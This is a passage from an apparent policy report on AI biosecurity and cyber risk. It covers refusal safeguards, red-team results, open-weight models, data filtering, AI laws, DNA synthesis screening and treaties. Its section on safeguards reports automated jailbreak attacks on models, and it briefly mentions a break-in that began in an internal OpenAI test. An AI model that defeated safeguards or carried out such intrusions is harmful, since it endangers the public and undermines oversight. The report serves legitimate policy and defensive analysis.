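The comparison used a single question, graded by the colleague who wrote it. Three of the open-weight models also made a second attempt at a different setting, where DeepSeek scored only 60 percent. The comparison cannot show how often Opus 5.5 refuses harmless questions or which model is best at biology. It shows that a researcher whom Claude turned away could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents. Because the question was harmless, the result is weak evidence of how the open-weight models would handle a dangerous one.

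Vetted access also has drawbacks. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's cyber programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use it, and scientists elsewhere had to use weaker models. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

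### How well the safeguards hold

Astra's refusals are much harder to defeat than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's own tests. The table shows how often each model refused when an automated attacker tried to get round its training, with the classifiers switched off.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe-risk biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
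| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI chose attacks designed to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly and the improvement looks larger than it is. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar ones.

An outside test by SecureBio gave more modest results. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. Astra also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. Some of the 17.1 percent that got through may reflect a disagreement between OpenAI and SecureBio about what to block. SecureBio has also pointed out that the answers that get through vary widely in risk.

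Four private companies looked for ways to defeat Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. In its own searches, OpenAI found some methods that produced help with cyberattacks, and it added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the safeguards have no serious weaknesses. Amodei writes that all models' refusals can fail, which is his reason for adding classifiers.

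Safeguards also work only where a company applies them. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal OpenAI test. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It has since extended monitoring and other controls to its internal use of Astra.

### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards outside the model do not constrain someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer cannot monitor their use, update a classifier or withdraw access. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but the user can alter the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that refusal training changes a model's behavior without removing its capabilities.

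Open-weight models therefore limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Suppose a hard task has a 2 percent chance of success without AI, 4 percent with the best open-weight model and 6 percent with an unprotected closed model. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower an attacker's chance from 6 percent to 4, because the attacker could still use the open-weight model. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, so restrictions on a closed model mostly delay attackers' access to similar capabilities.

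AISI estimated that closed models lead open ones by four to seven months in hacking, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for biology. Developers of closed models try to stop others from training on their models' answers, because that might reproduce the models' abilities without the safeguards.

Outsiders often know less about the biological risks of open-weight models. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that only three of seven developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. The other four included DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM, although they may have published more since.

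When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that someone would alter them, so it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and tested that version. The altered model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. This test is more relevant for an open-weight model than counting refusals, but it covers only the methods the developer thought to try.

### Can developers remove the knowledge?

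Developers can limit the hazardous knowledge that people could extract from a model by filtering it out of the training data, as OpenAI did to some extent for gpt-oss, or by trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filtering may remove knowledge that scientists need for vaccines, and that a model may use harmless material to work out some of what was removed. It also warns that unlearning can often be reversed with modest effort.

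The best-known experiment on filtering training data, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), had more encouraging results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on data with material related to biological threats removed. Restoring this knowledge was far harder in the filtered models than in models protected only after training, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it. The researchers measured knowledge with written questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would reduce anyone's success in a laboratory.

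Filtering is probably more useful against novices than against experts, who already know what to look for. Sceptics object that much of the filtered information is public, so a model with a search tool might find what its developer removed. But a novice would then depend more on finding the right sources and judging them, which are two of the things models seem to help with most.

Filtering training data is likely to work better in biology than in cyber. A developer can leave out a small body of specialised virology and still have a useful general model. The skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it, so filtering out the material that teaches them would damage one of the main things customers pay for. A developer has to filter the data before training and cannot add this protection later to copies that people have already downloaded.

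## What do laws and controls outside the models require?

Many of the safeguards developers put on their models are voluntary, but laws can make developers keep their promises. Governments can also control the physical materials an attacker needs to make a biological weapon, no matter which model the attacker uses.

### Deaths and dollars in the law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company fails to follow its framework.

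New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its first version had its own definition of serious harm, but amendments in 2026 largely replaced the text with language modelled on California's law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025.

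| Text | Weapons | Cyber | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | A serious crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
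| EU code of practice | Lower barriers to CBRN attacks, or greater impact | Lower barriers to large, sophisticated cyberattacks, or greater impact | No figure |

Both American definitions equate a number of deaths with an amount of damage in dollars. California's implies about $20 million per victim, New York's first version implied $10 million, and OpenAI's policy implies about $100 million. Legislators probably picked round numbers without meaning to put a price on a life. Under California's law, an AI-run cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody would be a catastrophe, and so would a pandemic that killed ten million people, though its death toll would be 200,000 times the threshold.

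The law's figures are only a minimum, so it is compatible with the view that biological attacks are graver than cyberattacks, but it gives developers the same duties for both. The minimum is also low enough to include attacks far smaller than a pandemic. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack would have qualified if a model had given the cult expert-level help. The anthrax letters killed or sickened 22 people, which is too few to qualify.

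California's law also requires less of the model for CBRN weapons, where helping a person is enough, than for cyberattacks, which count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model as an assistant to shut down hospitals and 60 patients died, the attack might fall outside the definition, even though a poisoning with the same death toll and the same amount of help would fall inside it. A court might also find meaningful oversight in the 2025 espionage campaign, because people still made a few critical decisions. The looser rule covers all CBRN weapons, however, so it does not single out biology.

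The definition in SB 53 covers expert-level help to anyone, including a trained biologist, and doesn't mention novices. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that last year's chatbots gave the same ones. Uplift studies face a similar problem in choosing a baseline.

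The EU code lists four systemic risks without ranking them: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For both CBRN and cyber offence, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. The first part of the test covers help for novices, and the second covers help for people who are already skilled.

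The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are the closest thing it has to an order of priority. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death. The difference presumably reflects urgency, because officials may still be able to limit a disruption while it is happening.

### A checkpoint that hacking lacks

A biological weapon requires physical material, whereas a cyberattack requires little more than a computer and an internet connection. Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between knowing about biology and being able to use it. A supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems legitimate, and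 then fills, delays or refuses the order.

Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also costs AI developers little, because the suppliers do most of the work. That may help explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking the US government to make screening compulsory. According to Hindustan Times, the letter calls screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the background.

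How much protection screening gives depends on how many suppliers take part. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. Sentinel wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and each caught 90 percent of dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would be stopped 72 percent of the time. Someone who knew which suppliers did not screen would have a much better chance of getting the order filled, so Sentinel also wants policies and public disclosures to keep attackers uncertain.

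### From voluntary screening to a funding rule

The history of screening in the United States begins with a 2002 experiment in which scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations responded in the mid-2000s by developing screening software that DNA companies could choose to use.

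In April 2024 the White House went further and made screening a condition of federal research money. Laboratories with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency.

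President Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the order for leaving the status of the existing rules uncertain. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff noted in a letter that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was still unclear whether a replacement existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

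The delay caused practical problems for suppliers. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) explains that a stricter stage of the older standard was due on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even ones that do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

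The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The main requirements, as described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, are these:

- Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
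- Benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their screening.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible. The 2024 framework relied mostly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, so the biggest changes are independent testing and these penalties.

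### What the critics say

Most of the experts *Science* magazine consulted welcomed the policy, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Science* article. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said the policy would make misuse harder but that some key terms were still vague.

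The largest gap is that the rule binds only people who take federal research money, which a novice working alone or a doomsday cult would not have. The rule would apply directly to an insider like Bruce Ivins, but it protects against most other attackers only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Esvelt hopes they will. NTI thinks suppliers with both federal and private customers may do so, but that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

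Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, wants the government to regulate his industry. He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it may win business from companies that screen.

Money is also a problem for NIST, whose duties under the policy depend on available funding. Endy doubts whether NIST will get enough for the work it must do in a short time. A future president could revise the policy without asking Congress.

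Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She thinks screening is necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

AI may also weaken screening. Gammack warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can design sequences that look unfamiliar but have a dangerous function. Monrad and colleagues think that many current screening methods may be inadequate without updates, partly because of what AI agents can now do. They have promoted screening for years and are working on better software, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective.

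One possible remedy is to mark AI designs so that others can recognise them. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind researchers have tested a watermark that remains in a protein after a laboratory makes it. A watermark would identify only designs from tools whose developers chose to include it, so it would do little against a tool that an attacker had built or altered.

### Extending the rule to everyone

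Trump's 2025 order called for more than a funding rule. It gave officials 180 days to develop and implement a strategy that included "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening outside federally funded research, according to the text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The only such provision in the November policy is that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders.

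Congress could close the gap with S. 3741, a Senate bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever funds the work. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The House has a narrower bill, and California is considering its own. NTI wants Congress to merge the two federal bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. It also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

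Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if a law covered the whole American market, foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling there, even without a treaty. This would work best on companies that depend on American customers. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and suggests adding screening to the agenda of US–China talks on AI. Neither government would have to give up much, and they could check each other's suppliers more easily than they could check each other's AI models.

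### Several layers of defence

RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon. According to Hindustan Times, RAND proposes a combination of restricting access, screening materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks.

Controls outside the model still work when an attacker switches to another model. In an invented example, safeguards on a closed model stop 80 percent of would-be attackers from getting the help they need, and screening stops 72 percent of those who remain, so 5.6 percent get past both. If all the would-be attackers switched to an unprotected open-weight model, 28 percent would get through, compared with all of them if there were no screening.

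Sentinel is starting to look at other places where someone might notice an attacker, such as companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. It also wants better ways to pass warnings to the police. Several companies might notice the same suspicious customer, even though one order or conversation may mean little. Sharing such warnings would expose innocent researchers to investigation, so the system would need a way to clear them quickly.

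None of this does much to prevent chemical attacks, since chemical weapons do not require synthetic DNA. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that companies and governments concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread between people, because each involves different technical steps. They also want security-cleared staff from governments and AI companies to work together, since governments have intelligence on real attackers and companies have records of what users ask.

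In autumn 2026, the UK set up the AI Biosecurity Lab for some of this cooperation. The lab is meant to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to give the lab access to its models.

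That is a lot of money for a field with so few experiments. The government's share alone could pay for dozens of laboratory trials like Active Site's. But the two companies could supply two thirds of the funding for a laboratory whose findings might make their products look dangerous. Its results will be more convincing if it can publish them without the companies' approval.

### What the treaties forbid

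The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological ones. The convention covers biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already bans those designed with AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiations over a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union joined the convention at the start but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

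The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Its inspectors also visit chemical plants, where they can compare quantities of listed chemicals with the plant's records. That approach works poorly in biology, because living agents multiply and the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons.

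These treaties are a better legal argument for treating biology as a distinct category than the definitions in American AI laws. The major powers have all renounced biological weapons, at least on paper, but many openly maintain cyber forces. International agreements on cybercrime deal mainly with criminals, and no treaty requires states to give up hacking one another. However, the same argument applies to chemical weapons, so it does not depend on how many people a pandemic could kill.

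### Amodei's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He compares powerful models to aircraft and wants qualified outsiders to test each model before release for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei worries most about biology, but his proposal would apply the same legal requirements to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The proposal is also Anthropic's, and a large company can afford such testing more easily than a small competitor.

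If testing were mandatory, a regulator would have to decide whether the companies' precautionary standard, that they "cannot rule out" a danger, is legally enough to keep a product off the market. In biology, the regulator might have only written tests as evidence. A court may expect a government to show more than that the danger can't be ruled out.

In September 2026 Amodei also called for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would add little to the law against making these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires its members to prohibit them within their territory, and American law allows a life sentence for anyone who develops one. A further offence for using AI would not deter someone willing to commit mass murder.

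A ban could matter more if it also placed duties on developers and governments, such as keeping safeguards on models or investigating suspicious use. It might also make violations slightly easier to discover, because AI companies hold records of what their users asked. This kind of evidence did not exist when the Soviet Union was hiding its biological weapons programme. But a state that ran its own model on its own computers would leave no such records with anyone else.
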